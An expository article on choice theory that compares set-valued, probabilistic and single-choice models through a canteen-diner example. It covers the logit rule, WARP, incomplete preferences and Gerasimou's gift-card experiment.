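# Set-Valued, Probabilistic and Single-Choice Models of What an Agent Will Choose

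## What does each of the three kinds of model say?

A model of choice is a rule that links the options open to an agent with the option the agent takes. Economists and psychologists use much the same formal objects whether the agent is a shopper, a voter, a firm or a laboratory volunteer. Models differ in how definite their predictions are. Set-valued models give only a list of the options the agent might choose, probabilistic models assign a probability to every option, and single-choice models predict the one option the agent will take.

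Models that predict a list of options or a single option belong to deterministic choice theory, while those that predict probabilities belong to stochastic choice theory. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, call these the two main strands of the field. In their view, deterministic models come with a clear test of whether a person chooses rationally, but are hard to connect to data and too coarse to describe how people depart from them. They add that researchers can estimate a stochastic model directly from repeated choices, but it is then less clear when the person counts as rational. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) point out in *Inferential Choice Theory* that most economics textbooks start from the list and derive preferences and then utilities from it.

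A small example shows how the three kinds of model differ. A diner eats every working day at the same canteen, which offers three dishes, a, b and c. Their utilities, numbers for how much she values each dish, are 10, 10 and 8.

### The definitions

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. On a normal day the diner's menu is {a, b, c}; when c has sold out it is {a, b}. $S$ stands for any menu.

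A set-valued model, or choice correspondence, is a rule $C$ that gives for each menu $S$ a set $C(S)$ of options from that menu. Most authors require the set to contain at least one option. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) also allows an empty set, which suits a person who may put off choosing. A set-valued optimiser is the special case in which $C(S)$ contains every option that no available option beats. For the diner, $C(\{a,b,c\}) = \{a,b\}$, because $a$ and $b$ both have a utility of 10, the highest on the menu.

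Authors interpret the list differently, and the interpretation affects what could count as evidence against it. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* describes the members of $C(S)$ as the options that the decision maker "might choose". For Ok and Tserenjigmid, they are the options that the agent "deems worthy of choice". These can differ. A diner who thinks a and b equally good, but takes a every day out of habit, deems b worthy of choice and never eats it. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) make the first interpretation exact by saying that an option "can be chosen" if the agent chooses it with positive frequency. On that definition, the habitual diner's set is {a}. For prediction, the safest reading is that whatever the agent takes will come from the list, though some members of the list may never be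 chosen.

A probability model, or stochastic choice function, assigns a number $P(x,S)$ between 0 and 1 to each option $x$ and menu $S$. The numbers for the options on a menu add up to 1, and an option missing from the menu gets 0. Ok and Tserenjigmid distinguish an empirical reading, on which $P(x,S)$ is the share of occasions on which a person took $x$ from $S$, from a theoretical one, on which it is the actual probability of that choice. The theoretical reading covers both a person whose behaviour is itself random and a person who chooses deterministically but whose modeller has only partial information. In studies of whole populations, $P(x,S)$ is the share of people who choose $x$ from $S$, and each person may always choose the same thing. A value of 0.468 for dish a could therefore mean that one diner chose it on 46.8% of occasions, or that 46.8% of diners always choose it from that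 menu.

The best-known probability model is the logit rule, which many fields call softmax. It makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility times a precision parameter $\beta$:

$$P(x,S)=\frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{\sum_{y\in S}e^{\beta u(y)}}$$

Here $u(x)$ is the utility of $x$, and the sum runs over everything on the menu. With $\beta = 1$, dishes a and b each get a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and c gets $e^{8}$, about 2,981. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of about 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The psychologist Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that a formula of this shape follows from two conditions, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restate. One is that each option has some chance against any other in a straight pair. The other is Luce's Choice Axiom: the probability of taking a dish from the full menu equals the probability that the choice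 falls within some smaller group containing the dish, times the probability of taking the dish when only that group is on offer. A consequence is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The odds of a against c are $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, whether or not the canteen is serving b. (Economists also derive the formula from utilities that fluctuate at random.)

A single-choice model, or choice function, is a rule $f$ that assigns one option $f(S)$ to each menu $S$. Under one such rule, the diner chooses the dish with the highest utility and breaks ties alphabetically, so $f(\{a,b,c\}) = a$.

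All three models cover every menu, including the smaller ones:

| Menu | Set-valued optimiser | Logit rule, precision 1 | Single choice, alphabetical ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | {a, b} | a 0.468, b 0.468, c 0.063 | a |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | a 0.5, b 0.5 | a |
| {a, c} | {a} | a 0.881, c 0.119 | a |
| {b, c} | {b} | b 0.881, c 0.119 | b |

Where there is no tie, the optimiser and the single-choice model give the same prediction. The logit rule differs from both on every menu. The optimiser uses only the ranking of the utilities, while the logit rule also uses the size of the gaps between them. If the cook improves c until its utility is 9.99, the optimiser's set is still {a, b}, but the logit probability of c rises from 0.063 to about 0.331.

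### Twenty lunches

Suppose that somebody records what the diner eats on twenty days, with the full menu on offer each time. She takes a on 14 days, b on 5 and c on 1. (The numbers are an invented illustration.)

Nineteen of these lunches lie inside the optimiser's set, and the one lunch of c lies outside it. The model places no restriction on the split between a and b, so nineteen lunches of a and none of b would have fitted equally well, as would strict alternation. The model is still strict, even though it allows two of the three dishes each day. Three dishes over twenty days allow $3^{20}$ sequences, nearly 3.5 billion, and only $2^{20}$ of them, about a million, contain no c. The model therefore allows only about 3 in every 10,000 possible records, and the diner's record is not among them. Perhaps she misread the board that day. The set-valued model cannot account for such a mistake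 unless the analyst adds an account of error.

The logit rule permits all 3.5 billion sequences but makes some far more probable than others. Its expected counts are about 9.4 lunches of a, 9.4 of b and 1.3 of c, so the one lunch of c is close to expectation. The 14 to 5 split between a and b fits less well. Since a and b have the same utility, the rule gives each an equal chance whenever the choice is between them. A split at least that uneven would then occur in about 6 per cent of sets of 19 such choices, which is some reason to doubt the rule, but not enough to reject it.

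The coin calculation also assumes that each lunch is an independent draw with the same probabilities, which is not part of the definition of $P$. Balakrishnan and colleagues adopt this assumption explicitly when they turn to statistical tests. A diner who gets tired of option a after three days in a row violates it, but her long-run shares might still be exactly those of the logit rule, because $P$ gives the probabilities of choices from each menu and not the order in which they occur.

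The single-choice model permits only one of the 3.5 billion sequences, twenty lunches of a. It is right on 14 days and wrong on 6. On one of those six days the diner ate c, a dish she supposedly values less than a. On the other five she ate b, which is just as good as a, so the error may come entirely from the alphabetical rule. Someone who has only the single-choice model, without the utilities behind it, cannot tell these two kinds of error apart.

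### Converting one kind of model into another

The simplest way to turn probabilities into a set is to keep every option with a positive probability. For the diner's observed shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, this gives {a, b, c}. For the logit rule it gives the whole menu, again {a, b, c}, whatever the utilities are, because an exponential is never zero. It therefore does not recover the optimiser's set, {a, b}, from the logit rule, even though both start from the same utilities. Keeping only the most probable options does recover that set, because a and b share the highest logit probability, 0.468. The same method gives {a} for the observed shares.

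Balakrishnan and colleagues find both methods too extreme for general use. The first would count as a genuine choice an option that a person picks once in a thousand times, probably by mistake, and the second would throw out an option that she picks 49 per cent of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that no method is uniquely best, and they use a family of cut-offs in between. Every method in the family discards information. For example, someone who takes a nine times in ten and b once in ten has the same positive-probability set as someone who takes each half the time.

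A tie-breaking rule turns a set-valued model into a single-choice model by picking one member of the listed set. Alphabetical order gives a and reverse alphabetical order gives b. "Whichever she did not eat yesterday" is also a sensible rule, but it does not yield a choice function in the strict sense, because the answer depends on what she ate yesterday as well as on the menu.

Tie-breaking can also introduce an inconsistency that the list did not contain. Suppose the diner chooses a from {a, b} and b from {a, b, c}. Both choices are optimal by her own utilities, but adding c, which she does not choose, has switched her from a to b. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), the standard consistency test for choices across menus. In the form that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give for single-choice models, WARP requires that an agent's choice stay the same when options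 she did not choose are removed. The optimiser's sets satisfy the corresponding condition for lists.

A single-choice model is formally a special case of both other kinds, because "she takes a" can be rewritten as the set {a} or as a probability of 1 on a. But if a tie-breaking rule picked a from the set {a, b}, the rewriting cannot restore that set, and nothing in the result shows whether b was equally good or worse. Balakrishnan and colleagues stress how much an analyst gives up by treating single choices as a complete description of what the agent would choose. Doing so excludes ties by assumption, and with them the standard model of the consumer, because no preference that allows for indifference can produce a choice correspondence with only one member on every menu.

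A set also doesn't determine probabilities. The set {a, b} is compatible with an even split and with a split of 99 to 1. Treating the even split as the default adds an assumption about the agent, and the logit rule makes that assumption whenever two utilities are equal. Raising the rule's precision from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of c to about 0.001. As precision increases without limit, the probabilities of a, b and c approach 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This limit leaves the same dishes as the optimiser's list, but it also divides the probability evenly between them, which the list does not.

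Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a more flexible recipe. Each option receives a tie-breaking weight $\alpha(x)$, separate from its utility, and the exponential formula then applies only to the options on the list:

$$P(x,S)=\frac{e^{\alpha(x)}}{\sum_{y\in C(S)}e^{\alpha(y)}}\quad\text{if } x\in C(S),\qquad P(x,S)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

If the weight of a exceeds that of b by about 1.03, the probabilities are 0.737 for a, 0.263 for b and 0 for c, which matches the diner's 14 to 5 split between a and b but makes her one lunch of c impossible. The weights may reflect earlier experience or mental association, which sway her choice without making a dish any better. The paper proves that probability models of this form, with lists that satisfy WARP, are exactly those that satisfy Luce's Choice Axiom once we drop the requirement that every option have a positive probability.

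Consistency of the lists does not determine the weights. WARP implies that an option the agent can choose from a large menu is also one she can choose from any smaller menu containing it, but it does not restrict how often she chooses it. For example, a diner might take a on 90 per cent of days from {a, b, c} and on 10 per cent of days from {a, b}, and take b the rest of the time. Her list is {a, b} on both menus, so her choices satisfy WARP. To exclude such a pattern, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues need a separate condition from probability theory, which requires the relative frequencies of the options she can choose from the larger menu to carry over to the smaller one.

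### Yes-or-no lists and graded degrees

A set-valued model is "possibilistic" in a yes-or-no sense, listing a and b as possible and c as not possible. Two neighbouring literatures work with degrees. In possibility theory, which Dubois and Prade survey in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, each state of affairs has a degree of possibility on an ordered scale from 0 to 1, and a plain subset is the special case where every degree is either 0 or 1. In fuzzy choice theory, an option can belong to the chosen set to some degree. Martinetti, Montes and colleagues, in *On a Correspondence Between Probabilistic And Fuzzy Choice Functions*, build on a formula that divides each option's probability by the largest probability on the menu. For the twenty lunches, this gives degrees of 1 for a, about 0.36 for b and 0.07 for c. They also use "choice function" for a rule that returns a set, so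 readers have to check which kind of model an author means by the term.

### Selten's areas, distributions and points

In experimental economics, Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, distinguished area theories, distribution theories and point theories. An area theory predicts that outcomes will fall within a certain subset of all possible outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, Selten (1989), gives the same definition and measures the area as the relative size of that subset. The set-valued optimiser is an area theory, and its area for a single lunch is two dishes out of three. A distribution theory gives a probability distribution and assumes that the observations are independent draws from it. The logit rule is a distribution theory if the analyst adds this independence assumption.

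The single-choice model differs from Selten's point theory, although the two look alike. A point theory gives one value for the central tendency (mean or median) of the observations. For a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, "it lies between 0 and 1" is an area theory, "every value in that range is equally likely" is a distribution theory, and "its mean is 0.5" is a point theory. The distribution theory implies the other two. A single observation of 0.9 is consistent with a mean of 0.5, and the mean could be 0.5 even if no observation ever equalled 0.5.

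A single-choice model predicts that the diner will choose a, so every lunch of b or c contradicts it. In Selten's scheme, it is an area theory whose area contains only one of the three dishes. Dishes have no mean or median, so the closest equivalent to a point theory would be the claim that a is the dish she chooses most often. The record of 14, 5 and 1 fits that claim but contradicts the single-choice model on six days.

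Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal (1980), in *Prediction Analysis of Economic Models*, use "point prediction" differently, to mean a prediction of one value for each separate observation. The alphabetical rule is therefore a point prediction by their definition. They contrast point predictions with set predictions, and they also distinguish absolute predictions ("if this, then always that") from actuarial ones ("if this, then that with probability .6"). They argue that economic theory naturally produces set predictions. A bargaining theory, for example, may predict only that the parties will not pass up a deal that benefits one and harms neither, and many outcomes fit that prediction. Narrowing the set to a single outcome typically takes strong further assumptions.

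They illustrate the trade-off with 24 years of Dutch data on whether the money supply and consumer prices rose, stayed about level or fell each year. One version of monetarist theory predicts that prices move the same way as the money supply, and it is wrong in 7 of the years. A looser version holds that the change in the money supply sets only a lower limit on the change in prices. It is wrong in 4 years, but it allows any of the three outcomes for prices when the money supply falls, so it could not have been wrong in those years.

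## Why would a model list more than one option?

The canteen diner's list was {a, b} because she valued the two dishes equally. Indifference is only one reason to list more than one option, and "might choose" means something different for each reason. The agent may find the options incomparable, or she may have a clear favourite that the modeller does not know. The modeller may also be listing which options are permissible, without predicting what the agent will choose.

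### Four ways to arrive at {a, b}

An indifferent diner has compared a and b and judged them exactly equal. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, quotes the economist David Kreps on such a consumer, who says "I would be happy with either x or y". Here "might choose" means that both dishes would leave her equally well off, so she would flip a coin or let the cook decide. If she likes coffee, adding a free cup to a is enough to end her indifference.

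A diner who finds the dishes incomparable has made no such judgement. Suppose a is healthier, b is tastier, and she has no settled rate for trading health against taste. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) argues that people can be "of several minds" about such trade-offs when the goods do not simply supply different amounts of the same benefit, and that this is no sign of irrationality. A patient may have the same difficulty choosing between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and one that offers 15 years at 90 per cent. In these cases, saying that an agent "might choose" either option means that neither choice would go against any preference the agent has. Standard theory excludes such cases by assuming completeness, the requirement that an agent rank every pair of options as better, worse or equal. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in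 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and hard to accept even as an ideal.

A model can also list several options because the analyst doesn't know enough to narrow the list. Suppose the diner strictly prefers a to b, but the analyst has only seen her turn down c. The analyst lists {a, b}, and "might choose" means "could choose, for all the analyst knows". If the analyst is sure that the diner has a strict favourite and makes no mistakes, seeing her choose a once from the full menu is enough to shorten the list to {a}, although nothing about her has changed.

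This kind of ignorance can occur together with incomparability. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, study what a modeller can infer from aggregate choices, such as vote totals, when some people may be unable to rank the options. Each option has an upper and a lower utility, so there can be pairs that a person cannot compare. The totals only bound the distribution of these utilities across the population. Beresteanu and Rigotti also show that an instrumental variable, roughly a factor that shifts choices but is unrelated to tastes, can refute the claim that everyone's preferences are complete. Intuitively, if all voters strictly ranked the candidates and voted by that ranking, such a factor could not change their votes. The paper applies these methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

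Finally, a list may belong to a theory of how people ought to choose. *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley 2015) treats lists this way and gives them a strong and a weak interpretation. On the strong interpretation, every listed option is endorsed, and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak one, the list means only that the agent should not choose the options left off. Bradley's example is a "vegetarian choice function" that removes every dish containing meat, though the remaining dishes need not be equally good. "Might choose" here means "may choose without fault". A diner who accepts the vegetarian rule and orders steak anyway has broken the rule but has not shown it to be wrong. The same order would be evidence against the list if it were meant as a prediction.

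### Optimal and maximal options

Once some options are incomparable, the word "best" becomes ambiguous. Amartya Sen separated its two meanings in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). Write $x \succsim y$ for "x is at least as good as y" and $x \succ y$ for "x is better than y". Then

$$\mathrm{Opt}(S)=\{x\in S : x\succsim y \text{ for every } y\in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Max}(S)=\{x\in S : y\succ x \text{ for no } y\in S\}$$

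An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option on the menu is better. The set-valued optimiser lists the maximal options. If the diner cannot compare a with b, neither dish is at least as good as the other, so the menu {a, b} has no optimal option. But neither dish is better than the other, so both are maximal and the optimiser lists both.

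Bradley proves that if preferences are transitive and a menu has an optimal option, its optimal and maximal options are the same. Suppose x is optimal and z is maximal. Then x is at least as good as z but not better, so the two are equally good. By transitivity, z is at least as good as everything on the menu, so z is also optimal. Complete and transitive preferences always yield an optimal option on a finite menu, so the two sets are the same in most textbook models.

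Gerasimou sets out two models of choice with incomplete preferences. In undominated choice, the agent chooses the maximal options, of which there is always at least one. In dominant choice, she chooses the optimal options if there are any and otherwise defers the decision, which leaves the list empty. Gerasimou cites the US Supreme Court as a possible real case of deferral, because it can choose almost freely which disputes to hear. Hitt (2019) argued that the Court leaves important questions unresolved to keep its rulings consistent. Justices who could not rank two types of complicated case might hear neither, whereas if they were merely indifferent, they would probably hear both about equally often.

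### The small-improvement test

Let a+ be dish a with a free coffee, and suppose the diner prefers a+ to a. On Monday she chooses b from the menu {a+, b}, and on Tuesday she chooses a from the menu {a, b}.

No complete and transitive preference allows both choices. Monday's choice implies that b is at least as good as a+. Since a+ is better than a, transitivity implies that b is also better than a, so she should have taken b on Tuesday. For example, if a is worth 10 and a+ is worth 10.1, b must be worth at least 10.1 to explain Monday's choice and at most 10 to explain Tuesday's.

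When two options are incomparable, a small improvement to one need not make it preferred to the other. Suppose an agent scores dishes for taste and for health, and prefers one dish to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Dish a scores 3 for taste and 8 for health, dish a+ scores 4 and 8, and dish b scores 8 and 3. The agent then prefers a+ to a, but neither is comparable with b.

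| Menu | Indifferent between a and b | Incomparable: maximal options | Incomparable: optimal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} | none |
| {a+, b} | {a+} | {a+, b} | none |
| {a+, a} | {a+} | {a+} | {a+} |
| {a+, a, b} | {a+} | {a+, b} | none |

The test can only provide evidence against completeness. If the diner had taken a+ on Monday, an analyst would have learned nothing about completeness, since incomparability permits that choice too.

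Even the pattern of b on Monday and a on Tuesday refutes only the combination of completeness and transitivity, so one could keep completeness and give up transitivity. In 1956 Luce imagined a long row of coffee cups, each with one gram more sugar than the last. A drinker might be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. The diner might likewise notice only differences in value of 1 or more. If a, b and a+ are worth 10, 10.6 and 11.2 to her, she prefers a+ to a and is indifferent between b and each of them. Both of her choices then make sense, and her preferences are still complete.

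Mistakes could also explain this pattern. Under the logit rule with a precision of 1, and with utilities of 10 for a and b and 10.1 for a+, she chooses b over a+ on Monday with a probability of about 0.475 and a over b on Tuesday with a probability of 0.5. If the two choices are independent, she makes both about 24 per cent of the time, even though her underlying preferences are complete and transitive. To rule out mistakes, an experimenter needs repeated choices or a bonus large enough to make them unlikely.

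The size of the bonus needed to settle the choice can help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, because any bonus will settle it for an indifferent agent. Mandler describes agents with incomplete preferences who will give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another, and who therefore have no well-defined marginal value for either. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, similarly uses incomplete preferences to explain several "anomalies", including the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for a thing they own than they would pay to acquire it. If someone finds a mug and five pounds incomparable, she can reasonably refuse to swap either for the other.

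A standard worry about agents like this is that they can swap their way to a worse option. A diner who cannot rank b against either a+ or a may swap a+ for b and then b for a, even though she prefers a+ to a. She can avoid the loss by remembering that she gave up a+ and refusing a for that reason. That defence seems adequate, but it makes her choices depend on her history, which no choice correspondence can express.

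### Eliaz and Ok's test on whole lists

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief among economists that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They argue that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness (their word for incomparability) by watching what an agent chooses. In Gerasimou's restatement, an agent is indifferent between x and y only if she chooses both or rejects both whenever both are on the menu. She is indecisive between them only if she chooses x and rejects y from one menu, but chooses y from another menu that also contains x.

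In the last row of the table, the diner finds a and b incomparable, and her list from {a, b} contains both. Adding a+ removes a from the list but leaves b on it. If she had been indifferent between a and b, adding a+ would have removed both. This is the small-improvement test again, applied to lists instead of single choices.

The pattern violates WARP because dish a can be chosen when b is available, yet b can be chosen from {a+, a, b} while a cannot. Eliaz and Ok therefore relax WARP to the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* (2007) connects that axiom with lists in which no available option beats a listed one and every unlisted option is beaten by a listed one. The list {a+, b} meets both conditions, since a+ beats a.

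Bradley discusses a related principle, which Sen called beta. Under this principle, if adding new options rules out one formerly choosable option, it must rule out all the other formerly choosable options too. Bradley thinks that agents may reasonably violate beta, because it makes sense only for someone who judges everything on a single scale. In an example he borrows from Robert Sugden, one racing car is faster and another is more manoeuvrable, so the fast one wins a head-to-head race and the manoeuvrable one wins when other cars are on the track.

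Gerasimou points out that Eliaz and Ok's test applies only to "regular" preferences. A preference is regular if, for any two options the agent cannot compare, there is a third option that is strictly better or worse than one of them and incomparable to the other. Gerasimou found that, among incomplete preferences with some indifference, none are regular when there are three options, 54 out of 85 are when there are four, and about 83 per cent are when there are seven.

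The other, more damaging limit is that undominated choice can't always distinguish indifference from incomparability, because it depends only on which options beat which. Relabelling all of an agent's indifferences as incomparabilities leaves every list the same. A split like the one between a and b is still good evidence of incomparability, but two options that always appear and disappear together might be equal or incomparable. Under dominant choice, the two cases produce different behaviour. An agent who is indifferent between a and b chooses both from {a, b}, while one who cannot compare them puts off choosing.

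Testing is also harder in practice if the analyst doesn't assume that preferences are complete. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that without this assumption, checking whether data fit preference maximisation is computationally hard and may require an infinite dataset.

### Lists from uncertain beliefs

An agent may know exactly how much she values each outcome and still be unable to rank her options, because she does not know how likely the outcomes are. In Bradley's example, she can choose among three bets on a coin of unknown bias, and her beliefs allow any probability $p$ of heads from 0 to 1. Bet l pays £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, bet m loses £5 on heads and pays £10 on tails, and bet n pays nothing either way. The expected values are $15p-5$ for l, $10-15p$ for m and 0 for n.

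| Probability of heads | l | m | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −£2 | £7 | £0 |
| 0.5 | £2.50 | £2.50 | £0 |
| 0.8 | £7 | −£2 | £0 |

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an agent should choose only among E-admissible options, those that have the highest expected value under at least one probability in her set. Bet l has the highest expected value when heads is likely, and bet m does when tails is likely. Bet n never does, because at every value of $p$, l or m has an expected value of at least £2.50. The list of E-admissible options is therefore {l, m}.

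Under maximality, the agent drops an option only if a single rival does at least as well under every probability in her set and better under at least one. Bet l does worse than n when $p$ is below one third, and m does worse than n when $p$ is above two thirds. Neither bet therefore rules out n, and the maximal list is {l, m, n}.

The small-improvement test works here too. Adding £1 to both payoffs of l does not make it beat n, because its expected value is still negative when $p$ is below 4/15. The bonus would have to be at least £5 for l to do at least as well as n whatever the coin's bias.

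Bradley prefers maximality because E-admissibility keeps n on the list when the menu is {l, n} or {m, n}, but removes it when all three bets are available. A defender of Levi could reply that n is a poor choice because the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between l and m, which has an expected value of £2.50 at every $p$ and so beats n outright. That reply works only if the coin toss is on the menu. Bradley notes that the two rules give the same list when all such mixtures are available, which suggests that the dispute is partly about which options the agent has.

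Maximal lists can also be too long. Compare a bet that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads with one that pays a penny regardless, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet has the higher expected value only if the chance of heads, $p$, is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999. That is enough to keep it on the list for an agent who rules out no value of $p$, and E-admissibility does not remove it either. Bradley concludes that such agents may have no compelling rule that lists only reasonable choices. Maximality is a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, so its list is best read as the options the agent has not ruled out.

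### What people choose when they may tick several options

Gerasimou tested these ideas in a laboratory at St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Each subject saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. In the forced-choice version they had to tick at least one, and in the free-choice version they could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Gerasimou excluded nine people who always ticked everything or always postponed, and analysed the remaining 273.

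The payments gave subjects a reason to tick with care. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random. Subjects who had ticked everything on it received a random item and £2.40. Those who had ticked only some items picked an item and got £2.40 if they had ticked it or £1.20 if they hadn't. Those who had postponed picked an item and got £2.10.

To compare the ticks with each model, Gerasimou looked for the preference whose predicted lists were closest to the subject's own, measured by Jaccard distance. The Jaccard distance between two lists is the share of the options in either list that are not in both. If the model's list is {a, b}, ticking only a gives a distance of 1/2 and ticking only c gives a distance of 1. Gerasimou counted a total distance of 5 or less over the 50 menus as a good fit. None of the 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random in each version had a total below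 13.

| Best-fitting model | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 |
| Undominated choice, incomplete preferences | 16 | 7 |
| Dominant choice, incomplete preferences | 0 | 37 |
| None within 5 | 61 | 61 |

Incomplete preferences therefore gave the best account of 60 people, or 22 per cent of the total, even though Gerasimou credited any tied fit to complete preferences. Indifference was even more common. Of the 151 people whom some model fitted well, 119 had at least one pair of options that the analysis classed as equal. In the dominant-choice group, 30 of the 37 people had both indifferent and incomparable pairs. This is the study's most convincing evidence that the two states differ, because postponing a choice clearly distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Of the 23 people in the undominated-choice group, 16 had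 preferences regular enough for Eliaz and Ok's test, but their apparent indifferences could equally be incomparabilities.

In the forced version of the two-item menus, subjects ticked one item 84 per cent of the time and both 16 per cent. In the free version, they ticked one item 75 per cent of the time, ticked both 14 per cent and postponed 12 per cent. The comparison is rough because these were different people in different sessions, but it suggests that postponing mostly replaced single choices. An analyst who saw only the forced data would have read many of those single ticks as strict preferences.

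People may tick an item even if they like another on the menu more. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, explain that the value of a set {x, y} to someone who prefers x depends on how the final item is chosen from it. If chance decides, {x, y} is worse than {x}. If she decides later and might change her mind, it can be better. Gerasimou's subjects got a random item if they ticked everything, and chose for themselves later if they ticked fewer. A person unsure of her future tastes had some reason to tick three items out of four, since that lowered the risk of the £1.20 penalty. People ticked three out of four on 27 per cent of the four-item menus, and all four on only about 3 per cent. Gerasimou looked for a systematic taste for flexibility and found no notable pattern, but concedes that the design does not strictly rule out ticking inferior items.

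The classifications were not very stable either. When Gerasimou split each person's choices into two halves, the same model fitted best in both halves and overall for 50 of the 77 well-fitted people in the forced version, but for only 15 of the 74 in the free version. In the free version, 17 people moved from incomplete preferences in the first half to complete ones in the second. They may have been working out what they liked as they went along, in which case their incomparability was temporary.

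Other experiments point towards real indecisiveness. Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, let people postpone a choice but not select several items. For most of the occasional postponers who were not yet fully rational, dominant choice with incomplete preferences explained behaviour better than standard rational choice did. The data could not separate indifference from incomparability, since each active choice named only one item. Qiu and Ong (2017) designed an experiment to separate the two and found strong evidence of indecisiveness.

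In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) work out which choices under uncertainty broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and treat any other choice as a sign that the person cannot rank the options. Flexible models with complete preferences also could not explain many of the choices that conflicted with standard expected utility. Halevy and colleagues traced their subjects' deliberate randomisation to three sources: indifference, incomplete preferences, and hedging, in which a person strictly prefers a mixture to either option alone.

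## What observation would prove a set-valued model wrong?

If a modeller means a list as a prediction and writes it down in advance, one choice from outside the list refutes it. The canteen diner's one lunch of c refutes the list {a, b}, provided that a and b had not sold out before she arrived, since the list was only for the full menu. The prediction is then wrong whether the modeller misjudged her utilities or she misread the board.

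No pattern of choices within the list counts against a set-valued model. If the agent ate a on every rainy day and b on every dry one, somebody could use the weather to predict her lunches better than the list does, but the list would still be right every day. The exception is a stricter reading that requires her to choose every listed option with some positive frequency. On that reading, a thousand lunches of a and none of b would be evidence against listing b, but never proof, because a positive frequency can be arbitrarily small.

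A modeller could avoid nearly all risk by listing the whole menu, which is why methods of scoring set-valued predictions penalise long lists.

### When the modeller does not say which preference

Economists often claim only that some complete and transitive preference generates the diner's lists, without specifying the preference or the lists. A lunch of c does not refute this claim, because c may be the dish she likes best. Testing the claim requires comparing her lists across menus. Suppose for now that the analyst can see each full list, including the dishes she would have been willing to take but didn't.

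Two conditions that Sen called alpha and beta govern the comparison. Here $B$ is a smaller menu contained in a larger menu $A$:

$$\alpha:\quad \text{if } x\in C(A) \text{ and } x\in B, \text{ then } x\in C(B)$$

$$\beta:\quad \text{if } x,y\in C(B), \text{ then } x\in C(A) \text{ exactly when } y\in C(A)$$

Alpha means that an option the agent can choose from a menu stays choosable when other options are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest whose host offers her the last apple in the fruit basket. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her list is therefore {apple} from the menu {apple, orange, nothing} but {nothing} from {apple, nothing}, which violates alpha.

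Sugden's racing cars violated beta, the condition that if two options are both choosable from a menu, then adding options must leave both choosable or neither. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) describes another violation, by a traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea. Only Amsterdam is choosable when the menu is Amsterdam and Brussels, but both places are choosable when Korea is paired with either city. From all three, Amsterdam and Korea are choosable. These choices satisfy alpha but violate beta, because Brussels and Korea are both choosable as a pair, and only Korea remains choosable when Amsterdam is added.

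Sen proved in 1971 that the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is equivalent to alpha and beta together. Under WARP, if the agent can choose x when y is available, she must also be able to choose x from any menu that contains both and from which she can choose y. A visitor violates WARP if he stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when his friend offers tea or cocaine. His list is {tea} from {tea, home} and {home} from {tea, home, cocaine}.

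Under WARP, some of the diner's lists can determine others. Suppose her list from {a, b} is {a} and her list from {b, c} is {b}. Her list from {a, b, c} can't contain b, because she was unwilling to take b when a was available. It can't contain c either, because then it would also have to contain b. So it must be {a}, and similar reasoning shows that her list from {a, c} is also {a}.

If the analyst has the list for every menu, WARP is a complete test because, as Schenone recalls, a complete and transitive preference generates the lists if and only if they satisfy WARP. Schenone adds a distinction between two faults that a violation can reveal. The agent's choices from pairs may not form a transitive ranking, or they may form one that she doesn't follow on larger menus. The traveller has the first fault. Her choices from pairs explain her choice from all three destinations, but they are not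 transitive, since Amsterdam beats Brussels while Korea ties with both. Schenone's other example, a shopper, has the second fault. Her choices from pairs rank apples first, bananas and kiwis tied, and dates last, but her list from all four fruits is {apples, dates}.

Like the diner with incomparable dishes, the traveller may be unable to compare Korea with either city. In that case, her lists contain exactly the options that nothing on the menu beats, and they rule out only a preference that is both complete and transitive.

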